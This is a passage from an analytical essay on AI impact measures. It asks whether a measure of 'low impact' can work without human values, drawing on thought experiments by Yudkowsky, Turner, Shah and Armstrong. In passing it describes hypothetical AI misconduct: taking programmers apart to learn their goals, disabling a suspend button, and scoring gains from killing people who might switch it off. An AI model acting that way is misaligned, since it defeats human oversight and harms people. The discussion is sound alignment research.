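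This is also where imagination is least reliable. In an earlier essay, *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky complained that aliens in films nearly always think like humans, even when they are made of crystal. He attributed this to the way people predict one another. A brain is too complicated to model neuron by neuron, so people use their own brain to imitate the other person's. This works for other humans, but it fails for a mind with emotions no human has had. Artists who drew alien invaders carrying off girls in torn dresses treated the girls' attractiveness as a fact about the girls, without reasoning about alien biology. In the same way, someone who imagines aliens listing the big effects of an action will probably imagine effects that seem big to a human.

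One commenter on the essay objected that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is weak advice without a description of the situations where people tend to make that mistake. The objection is fair, but deciding which details don't matter seems to be one of those situations.

The thought experiment still gives some reason to look for a value-agnostic measure, because nothing in the phrase "big effect" obviously refers to humans, but it can't show that such a measure exists. A counterexample, in which the aliens' measure misses a human catastrophe, can show that a species could solve this problem for itself without solving it for anyone else. It can't show that no value-agnostic measure exists, because the aliens might have overlooked a better measure.

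### The same argument for corrigibility

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* uses aliens in a similar way. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it. Telling an AI that its true goal depends on facts about its programmers doesn't achieve this, because by default a sufficiently advanced AI would take the programmers apart to learn those facts at the molecular level, update its goal, and carry on without them. The programmers want an AI that thinks about itself as they think about it. It would regard itself as unfinished, accept that its design might contain errors it can't see, and welcome outside attempts to fix them. The entry suggests that this attitude may have a compact core, which would be the same if aliens were building the AI, or if one AI were building another.

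It is easier to believe that aliens would arrive at our definition of corrigibility than at our measure of impact. Any builder who might have made a mistake has a reason to want an AI that accepts correction, whatever else the builder wants, and "let your makers correct you" can be stated without describing the makers' tastes. But a corrigible AI built by aliens would accept correction from the aliens. If it landed on Earth, it would have no reason to listen to us, even if its definition of corrigibility matched ours word for word.

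This is a small problem for corrigibility, because we could build our own AI and tell it that we are its makers. An impact measure might also have a universal form, such as "don't greatly change what your makers care about". But applying it would require knowing what the makers care about, and the measure was supposed to work without that information.

Even for the easier case, the Arbital entry recommends adding specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI has no incentive to disable, and treating the core principle as a second line of defence. If nobody can state that principle formally and check it, people have to rely on training, and an AI that accepted correction while it was weak might apply the same principle differently once it was much smarter. An impact measure based on people's sense of what aliens would agree to would need safeguards at least as strong.

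### Testing the premises on particular aliens

Suppose the aliens float in the atmosphere of a giant planet and care about wind patterns, while solid objects such as vases mean nothing to them. They would naturally describe the world by the speed and direction of its air currents, and their measure would compare those currents with and without the AI.

Whether the aliens' measure would protect humans depends on how finely it describes the air. If it tracks currents a metre across, it registers every human death, because people stir the air when they walk and breathe. But it also registers every ceiling fan and opened door, so an AI limited by it could do almost nothing on Earth. If it tracks only winds that blow over many kilometres, it misses the fans and doors, but it also misses the people. All human bodies give off roughly 0.8 terawatts of heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts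 of sunlight. If machines kept the power stations and factories running, a plague that killed everyone would change the heat that drives the wind by less than one part in 100,000. The plague could therefore score almost nothing, although a nuclear war would score high because of its fires and smoke.

Aliens the size of bacteria would have the opposite problem. They might model regions as small as a cubic micrometre, and a cup of tea contains about 250 trillion of those. Their measure would be very safe for us, since a finer description never lowers the distance, but it would give stirring the tea about the same score as releasing a plague.

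Suppose the aliens think so slowly that they notice only averages over 10,000 years. If they tracked the human population at all, they would notice our extinction. But a war that killed half of humanity, followed by a 200-year recovery, would lower the 10,000-year average by at most 1%. Any forecast of that average would be uncertain by far more than 1%, so the distance between the forecasts with and without the war would be very small.

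The hardest case may be aliens who are indifferent to minds. They might track populations, chemicals, machines and energy, and their measure would register most disasters that kill people. But suppose an AI left everyone alive, healthy and working, but constantly miserable. The misery would leave physical traces in people's brains, so a complete physical description would include it. Aliens who had to shorten that description would have no more reason to keep those traces than to keep the exact arrangement of leaves on a forest floor.

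All of these aliens could use the same definition of impact, such as "total variation distance over every process worth modelling on a macroscale", but disagree about what is worth modelling and what counts as large. So the second premise could be true of the wording while the third was false. Agreement on a definition isn't necessary for protection either, since the bacteria-sized aliens' measure would protect us even though no human would have chosen it. *Low impact* raises the same difficulty by describing the universe as "parsed by us" into variables, though it expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core.

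Yudkowsky could reply that "worth modelling" means worth modelling for anyone who wants to predict the world, whatever they care about. Humans build dams, burn forests and fly aircraft, so even the wind-loving aliens would have to model us to forecast the wind on Earth well. On this reading, the measure would register our extinction because so much else depends on us. This is probably the best version of the argument, and it deals with several of the cases above. It deals much less well with people in constant misery, if their misery has few effects on anything else. It also makes our protection depend on our influence, which would shrink if machines took over the dams and the aircraft.

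### The Pebblehoarders

Turner used aliens of his own to work out which events would matter to everybody. His Pebblehoarders are robots on the planet Pebblia who value only collections of pebbles. He asks how three events would look to one of them and to a human:

| Event | Pebblehoarder | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Every pebble on Pebblia turns into a worthless block of obsidian | devastating | unimportant in itself |
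| Humans on a distant planet are being tortured | unimportant | terrible |
| An asteroid strikes the Earth | terrible if it is on Earth | terrible |

The asteroid matters to a visiting Pebblehoarder because it can't collect pebbles if it is destroyed. Turner divides impact into two parts. *Objective impact* is what matters to agents in general, and *value impact* is what matters only to agents with particular goals. A promotion at work has both: the extra money would help with almost any goal, while the new position matters because this person wanted it.

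Aliens could identify objective impact as well as we can, so the thought experiment would succeed if objective impact included everything that people fear. But Turner points out that an objective impact needn't affect agents everywhere, and a Pebblehoarder safely at home on Pebblia wouldn't mind what the asteroid did to the Earth. The aliens' measure would protect us only if it tracked what agents *in our position* could still achieve, and the aliens would need some reason to track that.

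The line between the two parts is also less clear than it looks. In the discussion of Turner's essay, a reader asked whether an event has to affect half of all agents, a tenth, or one in ten thousand to count as objective. Turner thought the exact cut-off hardly matters, because natural events affect either a very high or a very low proportion of possible agents. Another commenter said that being admitted to a doctoral programme mattered mainly because it made studying AI alignment and seeing friends easier, and compared it to a $100 voucher for a video-game shop that the holder can't pass on to anyone else. The voucher increases what its holder can do, but only if the holder's goals involve that shop. Even the usefulness of cash depends on the setting, since dollars would be useless on Pebblia if everyone there traded in pebbles.

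Death, blindness and imprisonment are mostly objective losses for the people who suffer them, because they would get in the way of nearly any goal. Losses that leave people as capable as before fall only under value impact. If someone burns the last copy of a symphony, or a songbird that no crop depends on dies out, almost every possible agent can carry on as usual. Torture is a mixed case. The victims on Turner's distant planet presumably can't pursue their goals, which is an objective loss for them, but an AI might find ways to cause pain without disabling anyone.

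These losses can be large and serious. Suppose an AI changes people over several generations so that they become healthier, richer and more capable, but no longer enjoy anything or love anyone. Turner's objective part would count the large gain in ability but not the loss of enjoyment and love.

### Aliens as a calculation

More practically, Turner also used aliens to answer a critic of attainable utility preservation, who objected that the measure doesn't account for the past. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is to do exactly five jumping jacks in the history of the universe, and the agent has just done five. The measure would still treat the goal as unfinished. Turner answered that it is best to think of the agents pursuing the auxiliary goals as aliens, who wouldn't count someone else's jumping jacks as their own. The critic agreed that this made more sense but still found it a little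 strange.

This turns the thought experiment into something a designer could compute. The measure gives an action a high score if it greatly changes how well many aliens would do if each took control of the AI's body afterward and pursued its own goal. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the last column divides the total change by 20, the sum of the aliens' scores after the AI does nothing.

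| Action | Pebbles | Air currents | Crystals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Wreck the AI's own motors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kill everyone while people still repair the AI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kill everyone after machines have taken over the repairs | 10.1 | 6.1 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Burn every musical score and recording | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Human deaths matter to the aliens only because people help or hinder whoever controls the AI. If people repair the AI, their deaths are a large loss to the aliens. If people might switch it off, their deaths would be a large gain, which would also score high on the measure. But once people neither help nor hinder, their deaths hardly change the score. The panel of aliens therefore protects people less as machines take over more of the work.

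A designer could instead imagine the aliens taking control of people's bodies. Every death would then count heavily, because an alien can't use a dead body to collect pebbles. That would fix the fourth row but leave the fifth at zero, because an alien who wants pebbles has no use for music. To fix the fifth row, someone would have to know that music matters and add a music-lover to the panel.

### Would different minds choose the same variables?

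Aliens may not be able to divide up the world however they like, though we have assumed so far that they can. Temperature, for example, seems to be more than a human habit, and we might expect any good physicist to arrive at it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. These could be the detailed states of two separate regions of gas in a closed box. Each model explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by means of a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers instead of observing directly. Call Alice's latent Λ. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

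- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For a gas that has settled down, temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it very precisely in either region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

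The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. Beyond that, Bob can use any latent. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent Λ is natural, then X₁ and X₂ both contain its value, so it is part of the information they share. In Bob's model, everything they share passes through his latent, so his latent must determine Λ. The redundancy condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which is clumsy but meets the mediation condition, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines Λ even then, Alice must be able to compute Λ from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so she must be able to compute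 Λ from X₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The result is robust to small errors, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch is missing only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's majority.

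If Bob's latent determines Alice's, any change in the probabilities of her latent also changes the probabilities of his, by at least as much in total variation distance. So if Bob is an alien who includes his latent in his list of variables, his impact measure would register an AI that altered Alice's natural latent, even if he had never heard of it. This holds only if the translation between the two latents still works after the AI has acted. If an AI heated half the gas and cooled the other half, for example, the box would no longer have a single temperature to translate. A catastrophe may well break the regularities that made a concept natural.

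The assumption about predictions is a strong one for aliens. Alice and Bob must already give the same probabilities to the same observations and agree on how to divide those observations into X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about other things. Aliens who perceive the world at the scale of a bacterium, or over 10,000 years at a time, may make no predictions at all about the things humans can see. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about languages. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker can match their words for "horse" with one line in a dictionary because both formed the concept from similar experience. Explaining a horse to people who live where there are no horses takes a long description of its anatomy and behaviour.

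Natural latents also don't always exist, and some of the things people care about most may not meet the conditions for one. Suppose a woman is grieving and hides it perfectly. If X₁ is her brain and X₂ is the rest of the room, nobody can work out her grief from X₂, so her grief fails the redundancy condition. It might still be a natural latent between her brain today and her brain tomorrow, but an alien would need a reason to look there. The theorem best covers public facts that leave evidence in many places.

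### What separately trained networks have in common

Neural networks that learned from different data are a partial substitute for aliens, which we can't test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one has learned only from pictures and another only from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus yet on what the networks are converging toward.

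Models of physics and chemistry are the most relevant to aliens, since their subject matter depends least on human culture. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that took in molecules as strings of letters had internal representations clearly similar to those of models that took in atoms positioned in three dimensions. The better a model was at predicting the energy of a material, the more closely its representations resembled those of the best model. This is roughly what we would expect if the structure of matter pushed every competent learner toward the same concepts.

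Convergence between pictures and text is harder to measure. One common test takes about a thousand captioned pictures and finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model. It then finds the ten nearest neighbours of the picture's caption according to a language model, and counts how many match. Other tests compare all the distances at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that larger networks can get higher scores by chance, so they compared each score with scores for randomly shuffled captions. This correction lowered the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For matching neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together,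 but not in how far apart they place them.

Even the neighbours match only roughly. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a much larger collection. With about a thousand items, 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours matched, but with 15 million, only 0.8% did. In a small collection, both models might match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers counted the nearest hundredth of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed about the same at every size. They compare the differences between the models to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, with a tick sensing differences in heat and a bat sensing echoes.

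In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because some used stricter tests than others. In a larger collection, the ten nearest items are closer to the original, so matching them is harder. The correction for chance can also remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers in two networks, as Gröger and colleagues did. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether networks converge on the same overall structure.

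Rough agreement might be enough for an impact measure, which needs categories like "city" and "forest" much more than details like the angle of a car. These results therefore make it more plausible that different minds would all notice a ruined city. But the difference between what people mind and what they don't can be very small, as it was for the thyroid hormone and serotonin, and the networks agree least about fine distinctions.

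A bigger problem is that all these networks learned from data that people created or selected. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose which molecules to put in the databases. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four language models grouped concepts from the same topic, while only one grouped synonyms that look different in writing. This suggests that the models had learned which words tend to occur together in human writing, and that much of their agreement came from those patterns. Among the models of matter, the training data also shaped the representations more than the network's design did.

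Edamadaka and colleagues also found that when they gave the models molecules very different from those in the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement can therefore come from shared ignorance, and aliens who had never met a human might agree with one another about us for the same reason.

### Same concepts, different concerns

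Even if every capable mind had the concepts of temperature, city, person and pain, aliens would still have to decide how much a change in each of them matters. They could share our concepts and weigh those changes differently, just as a pathologist and a poisoner can share every concept in toxicology but have different goals.

Language models show a loosely similar split between understanding a question and deciding what to do with it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. The models' representations had an average similarity of 0.875 (1 means identical) in the layers before a simple test could detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. The high figure may be due in large part to the design of the networks, because in a separate comparison, networks with random weights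 scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The experiment also tested reasoning, not values, but it does show that similar descriptions of a problem can lead to very different processing afterward.

The argument can fail even with a concept that everybody shares, such as temperature. Aliens who live comfortably anywhere between −200 °C and 400 °C could have the same concept of temperature as we do and use total variation distance over large-scale variables, as a human designer might. To keep false alarms down, they would round temperatures to the nearest 100 degrees, since smaller differences mean nothing to them. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 15 °C. If an AI raised it to 45 °C, most of the planet would become deadly to people, but both temperatures round to zero. Unless another variable on the aliens' list registered the change, the AI's score would also be zero. In the coarse-grained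 bound, the term *w*, which covers the differences that a description ignores, would be tiny for these aliens and close to 1 for us.

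## The case that a safe and useful measure must contain values

The imaginary aliens' measures either missed human catastrophes or gave every ceiling fan a high score. Rohin Shah suspects that any measure designed without information about human values will have one of these faults. In 2018 discussions of Turner's early work, he argued that no impact measure can be safe, value-agnostic and useful at once. The measure would have to rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, but to be useful it would only have to let AI systems do most of what people already used them for.

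Shah acknowledged that he had no proof of the claim, and that he hadn't given an argument strong enough for everyone to mostly believe it. He still believed it, and thought anyone proposing a measure should explain how it avoids the conflict.

### A penalty of 1.01

Turner listed properties that a good impact measure should have, and Shah tested the list with a deliberately bad measure. Its penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 1.01 for every other action. If the agent's task is worth 0 when it does nothing and at most 1 when it succeeds, even a perfect plan scores 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the agent never acts.

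Shah thought this measure had every property on the list except perhaps one, that impact should be a "natural kind", meaning a real category rather than an arbitrary one. He found "anything other than doing nothing has an impact" a more natural idea than penalizing an agent for gains in ability as well as losses. People can disagree about what is natural, but nobody would want an AI that never does anything. Turner agreed that he had concentrated on preventing bad actions, and expected that it wouldn't be too hard to loosen the measure later while keeping it safe, whereas Shah's claim implies that this is the hard part.

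Value-free bounds do exist. If V, the change in what people care about, runs from 0 to 1, the 1.01 penalty is always larger than V and is therefore a valid upper bound. The total variation distance is another, much less arbitrary bound. Shah claims that no value-free bound permits enough actions. Even if Shah is right, part of the 2015 hope could still hold, because Yudkowsky wrote only that a safe measure didn't seem to need the kind of value information that would make it as hard as the whole alignment problem.

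### AlphaGo and the elder-care robot

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and hardly anyone considers this a catastrophe. Shah imagined a world where people prized human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo's win would have been one. A value-agnostic measure must give AlphaGo the same score in both worlds, since they differ only in what people value. A limit above that score would permit a catastrophe in the imagined world, while a limit below it would forbid a harmless program in ours.

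This proves that no single value-agnostic measure can be safe and useful for every population we can imagine. But Yudkowsky's hope was only about humans, and a measure designed without any knowledge of us might happen to suit us. To prove Shah's claim, someone would still have to show that no such measure suits the values people actually have.

Turner first responded that the criticism seemed impossible to falsify. He asked for a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, meaning one that would hardly matter to agents in general, and said he had yet to see one. He later gave a better answer, which was that an AI could beat people at Go and still leave them able to win again, for instance by switching it off. Losing once would do permanent damage only to a goal like "never be beaten", and Turner said that human goals aren't of that form. He is probably right, but this is a fact about human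 values, and a designer who relies on it is no longer value-agnostic, even though the fact is small and true of nearly everybody.

A commenter then suggested a goal of that form which some people may really have: never to cause extreme suffering, even in minds simulated on a computer. Turner doubted that this was a basic human goal, since anyone who held "this must never happen" as a goal would have to regard the universe as partly ruined by things that happened long ago. He agreed that impact measures do nothing to stop an AI from simulating suffering minds while reasoning, but he set this aside as a separate problem. Yet it is the kind of example he had asked for. If simulated minds can suffer, which people dispute, the suffering could be immense while everything outside the computer stays the same, so a measure of outside effects would score it near zero. A measure that also covered the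 computer's internal workings would have to distinguish these calculations from harmless ones, and it is hard to see how it could without information about what people care about.

Another commenter questioned whether the outcomes people fear involve more impact than the ones they want. People would like AI systems to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems. The commenter worried that the world would change faster and faster until people depended on AI for every decision and could no longer choose their own future. Good and bad versions of this future both involve enormous change. Turner replied that if each AI could change the world only slightly, this change would slow down. That seems true, but the limit would slow helpful systems as much as harmful ones.

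Shah's own test of usefulness was a request to design a robot that looks after elderly people. He tentatively claimed that attainable utility preservation would either be unable to do this or would carry out a catastrophic plan for some way of specifying the task. One of his reasons was that a good design teaches people things, and they might use what they learn to build a dangerous AI. This is an intuition about where the limit would have to be set. Shah didn't calculate any scores, and he said he didn't think he could produce a concrete case of clear failure.

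Turner also defended the method by arguing that the agent expects people to switch it off if they dislike what it does. Being switched off would greatly reduce what it could achieve, so the penalty discourages actions that people disapprove of, even though the formula contains no human values. Shah answered that if this effect were strong, he would call the method value learning. Turner himself had warned against basing an impact measure on value learning, which might fail.

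Turner has the stronger argument about the definition. Designers can state his measure without any information about values, because the overseers supply that information through their reactions. But those reactions protect people only from harms that the overseers notice while they can still stop them. The reactions don't make the agent much more useful either. Shah pointed out that the agent couldn't deflect an asteroid that was about to wipe out humanity, even though it would know that people wanted it to.

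Turner also objected that Shah's claim was too sweeping, since it covers every possible impact measure. Turner had spent two months on his own measure and perhaps five minutes thinking about how to relax it, and he said it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He compared Shah's reasoning to that of people who don't see how to build a human-level AI and conclude that it will take thousands of years. Shah thought a fairer comparison was with someone who names a particular obstacle, such as that AI systems can't form abstractions, and asks anyone with a plan how they would get past it.

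Turner's warning is a good answer to arguments from a string of failed proposals, but it doesn't answer the AlphaGo argument, which applies to every measure, including ones nobody has thought of. Turner later moved somewhat toward Shah's view. He suggested, with low confidence, that an impact measure might have to give up one of three things: allowing large effects, working without ready-made categories for describing the world, or assuming almost nothing about values. He still thought an agent could achieve small good effects without information about values.

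### The yellow light

Armstrong made a more formal argument in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019). He imagines a laboratory that announces a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three of them switch on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or switches on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

Everyone can see that it matters which. Armstrong asks what makes the yellow light the low-impact option, and his argument goes like this:

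1. Take a utility function that depends only on whether a yellow light shines in a certain room during a certain hour. If none does, all is well. If one does, the result is unimaginably bad.
2. For this function, starting a nuclear war is the low-impact choice, and switching on the yellow light is a catastrophe.
3. An AI that must have a low impact on *every* utility function can therefore never switch on the light. It can't do anything else noticeable either, since for any effect there is some function that abhors it.
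4. To be of any use, the AI must have a low impact on only some utility functions, and somebody has to say which ones.

The first three steps are sound, and restate the fact that some utility function always reaches the total variation bound. They show only that one value-free design, which protects every conceivable goal, leaves no useful actions. Other value-free designs might leave some, because designers might find a way to shorten the list in step 4 without consulting human values.

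Simplicity is a poor basis for choosing which functions to protect. The yellow-light function fits in a sentence, while human values may need a very long description. A rule that kept only the simple functions would protect a dislike of yellow lights but not human values.

On his website, TurnTrout, Turner answers the related objection that an agent who thinks every outcome equally good wouldn't care if a meteor hit the Earth. He says such agents are contrived, and that we are unlikely to meet or build one because it wouldn't do much. That is a fair reason to dismiss completely indifferent agents, but an agent that hates yellow lights isn't indifferent and might do a great deal to keep one switched off.

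Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, a utility function that is friendly to humans but extremely impatient. It treats every moment the AI spends waiting as murder, because the AI could have saved people who are dying in agony. Doing nothing is catastrophic under this function, but a measure that compares every action with the null action gives inaction a score of zero by definition, so it can't capture this harm.

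Shah replied that Armstrong's counterexamples resembled "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works well on every conceivable problem. Engineers get good results despite such theorems. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, but programmers have tools that answer the question for many of the programs people actually write. Similarly, an AI that learned to divide the world into sensible categories would probably not treat an unlimited aversion to yellow lights as a reasonable goal.

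Armstrong agreed and said this was his point. Someone has to define a "reasonable" utility function, at least partly, before the idea of low impact can be useful. He is right that the word "reasonable" determines which utility functions count. A learner that ignores the yellow light and keeps human concerns has learned something about what creatures like us want.

Shah's reply does succeed against the stronger idea that designers must write this definition down. He thought informal reasoning could justify expecting a good outcome, though not putting the chance of failure below one in a billion. So they disagree mainly about how much assurance is enough. Armstrong thinks choosing the functions is much harder than the rest of the problem, and says most people in the field treat it as something to add later. He thinks the same difficulty affects Oracles and corrigible agents. Shah had a similar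 objection to impact measures but didn't think it applied to corrigibility.

Turner objected that Armstrong had framed the argument wrongly, because a large effect on utility isn't the same as a large effect on *attainable* utility. If the auxiliary goal is to keep the room free of yellow light from now on, an agent that has just switched the light on can switch it off a moment later and still achieve the goal almost perfectly. A nuclear war would make most other goals far harder for the agent to achieve. With an ordinary mixture of goals, the war therefore gets a high impact score and the light a low one, as people would want.

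This answers the example but not the general argument. The largest change in attainable utility over all possible goals still saturates, and the average change can still be small when one goal is ruined, so the designer has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each.

### Vases and air currents

Experiments on side effects often test whether an agent avoids breaking a vase, on the grounds that the damage is irreversible. Armstrong points out that the second law of thermodynamics makes every action irreversible, and that the consequences spread outward at the speed of light. A robot that walks around the vase permanently changes the convection currents in the room. He asks why the agent should protect the pointless vase and not the currents. An agent that had to preserve both couldn't move, so a designer has to decide which features of the world matter and how large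 a change to each counts as small.

A commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts proposed a measure that doesn't mention values. It would count only features that stay useful for prediction, such as the energy in a system, the positions of its largest objects or the crystal structure of a rock. A vase left alone will still be there next year, so knowing about it helps anyone predict the room for a long time, while the exact pattern of the air currents is useless for prediction within minutes. The measure would therefore protect the vase and let the robot stir the air, so the example doesn't show that the choice requires human values.

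### The bucket of water

Armstrong's later example is harder to answer. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If the robot takes the fastest route, it will knock the bucket into the pool.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what it has to restore. If only the amount of water matters, it can refill the bucket from the pool. Restoring the balance of salts would take a lot of work, and getting back the same molecules would be impossible. Armstrong then describes three possible buckets. One contains ordinary water, another contains water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and the third contains the water from a dead husband's final bath, which his widow has kept.

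Turner replied that the robot would walk round the bucket and that this would do no harm. He thought talk of molecules missed the purpose of his measure, which is to stop an AI from taking power away from people. Armstrong agreed that walking round is fine in this setting, but argued that the robot must sometimes knock over the bucket, because a robot that avoided every loss that might be irreparable for *some* utility function could never do anything. Another commenter suggested lowering the weight on the penalty when the task is urgent, such as when there is a fire on the far side of the pool. The lower weight would reflect how much the fire matters but would give the robot no information about the water.

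A robot could recognize the industrial water without information about values. If the wrong salts would later make a nuclear reactor explode, a robot with enough foresight would predict a large release of energy. Measuring attainable utility might reveal a less dramatic difference, since losing a mixture that is expensive to replace sets back many goals more than losing a cheap one.

These methods don't help with the bath water. It is physically ordinary and doesn't drive a machine, and it is irreplaceable because the widow is attached to it. One commenter said that people rarely leave precious things unguarded in a cheap bucket where someone might trip over it, and that it's too bad for them if they do. This is a decent rule of thumb, but it comes from knowing how people treat the things they value.

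Krakovna told AXRP that she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. One reason to doubt it is that losing the bath water would be sad but not catastrophic, and a safe measure only has to prevent catastrophes. The example shows that a value-free measure will sometimes either permit a loss that matters or forbid a harmless shortcut. It supports Shah's claim only if losses of the same kind can be catastrophic. Some probably can. For example, people could become healthier and more capable but no longer enjoy anything.

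### Toxic waste and the Earth's orbit

Lindner and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between several reactions that produce different waste. Its reward is proportional to the rate of production. Its impact penalty, which has weight λ, is proportional to the mass of waste compared with an idle plant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reaction makes 10 units of product and 1 tonne of poison, and another makes 10 units of product and 3 tonnes of oxygen.

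| Option | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction with poison | 10 − λ | 9 | 6 | −1 |
| Reaction with oxygen | 10 − 3λ | 7 | −2 | −23 |
| Plant switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI chooses the poison until λ exceeds 10, and above that it shuts down the plant. No positive λ makes it choose the oxygen. Lindner and colleagues add that the penalty would discourage welcome surprises, such as a free way of removing carbon dioxide from the air while the plant runs.

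The example shows that this particular measure can't be both safe and useful. A replacement that tracked the health of people and wildlife downstream would give the poison a high score. But whoever chose those variables would probably do so because they assumed that health matters, and a chemist comparing masses of waste has no reason to assume that.

Choosing large, obvious variables doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument against measuring impact on macroscopic objects such as animals, mountains and planets. Suppose an AI realizes that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Under such a measure, killing every human would be a trivial change compared with displacing so much mass.

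The details are doubtful because the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic and nobody can forecast them a billion years ahead. But a rough calculation supports the same point over a shorter time. A one-tonne space probe that leaves the Earth at 10 kilometres per second pushes the planet the other way at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres per second. Over 100,000 years, this shifts the Earth by roughly five thousandths of a millimetre. Multiplied by the Earth's mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ kilogram-metres. Moving every human body 10,000 kilometres comes to only about 4 × 10¹⁸. So under a measure that adds up mass times distance moved, launching one probe would count as several times worse than a catastrophe that scattered all of humanity.

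A designer could give each variable its own scale instead of adding masses, but then someone has to decide how many millimetres of change in an orbit count as much as one death. Physics doesn't determine this weighting, and any weighting that protected people while still letting them launch probes would reflect how little they care about an orbit changing by a few thousandths of a millimetre.

### Pink cars

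In his own entry, Yudkowsky concedes that good consequences are difficult to handle. If an AI paints all cars pink, people will notice that their cars are pink, and whoever gave the order presumably wanted something to follow from that. We don't want the AI to blur everyone's eyesight to keep its impact down. The simplest remedy is to exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption would also cover their further spread.

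The difference is that people are happy with one consequence and would be horrified by the other. *Low impact* acknowledges that if an AI has to detect this difference directly, the measure is no longer simple, and simplicity was the reason for wanting it.

*Low impact* tries to separate a task's ordinary effects from dangerous ones without mentioning values. If an AI is asked to paint a car pink, most ways of doing so lead the owner to notice, while only a few lead to machines that eat the neighbours. So the AI could exempt effects that most ways of doing the task would cause, and count any unusually large effect as impact.

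Exempting a task's typical consequences fails when the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant. If most ways of doing it release a little radioactivity, the rule would exempt that release, and an AI that aimed for typical consequences would have a reason to release some. People would much prefer an unusually clean shutdown. To get one, the rule would have to treat an unusually small release differently from an unusually large one, and the small one is better because radioactivity harms people.

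"Most ways" is also hard to define. Suppose a plan is a series of steps with ten options at each. There are ten times as many plans with 21 steps as with 20, so the longest plans make up most of a simple count, and most of those will be bizarre. A designer could give more weight to plans that a person would be likely to choose, but people choose plans partly to avoid results they dislike, so the weights would contain information about their values.

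*Low impact* lists consequences that a generic measure would have to sort correctly. The lower hospital incomes and larger world population that result from a cure for cancer should count as low impact, while a leak from one power plant should count as high. The hardest case is an AI that helps prevent a hostile AI from consuming whole galaxies. This should also count as low impact, but its effect is far larger than any disaster on Earth, so a measure of size alone could not rank it below the leak. The entry says that sorting such a list without more information about values seems difficult but might be possible.

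Large benefits are harder still, because any valid bound gives them a high score, even if its designers know human values perfectly. They need an exemption, and writing one that allows a cure but not a plague requires specifying which result people want. This is the strongest support for the view that no value-free bound permits enough actions, but it applies only to large tasks. Painting one car with ordinary paint changes little that anyone cares about, so the argument doesn't settle whether a value-free measure could permit it.

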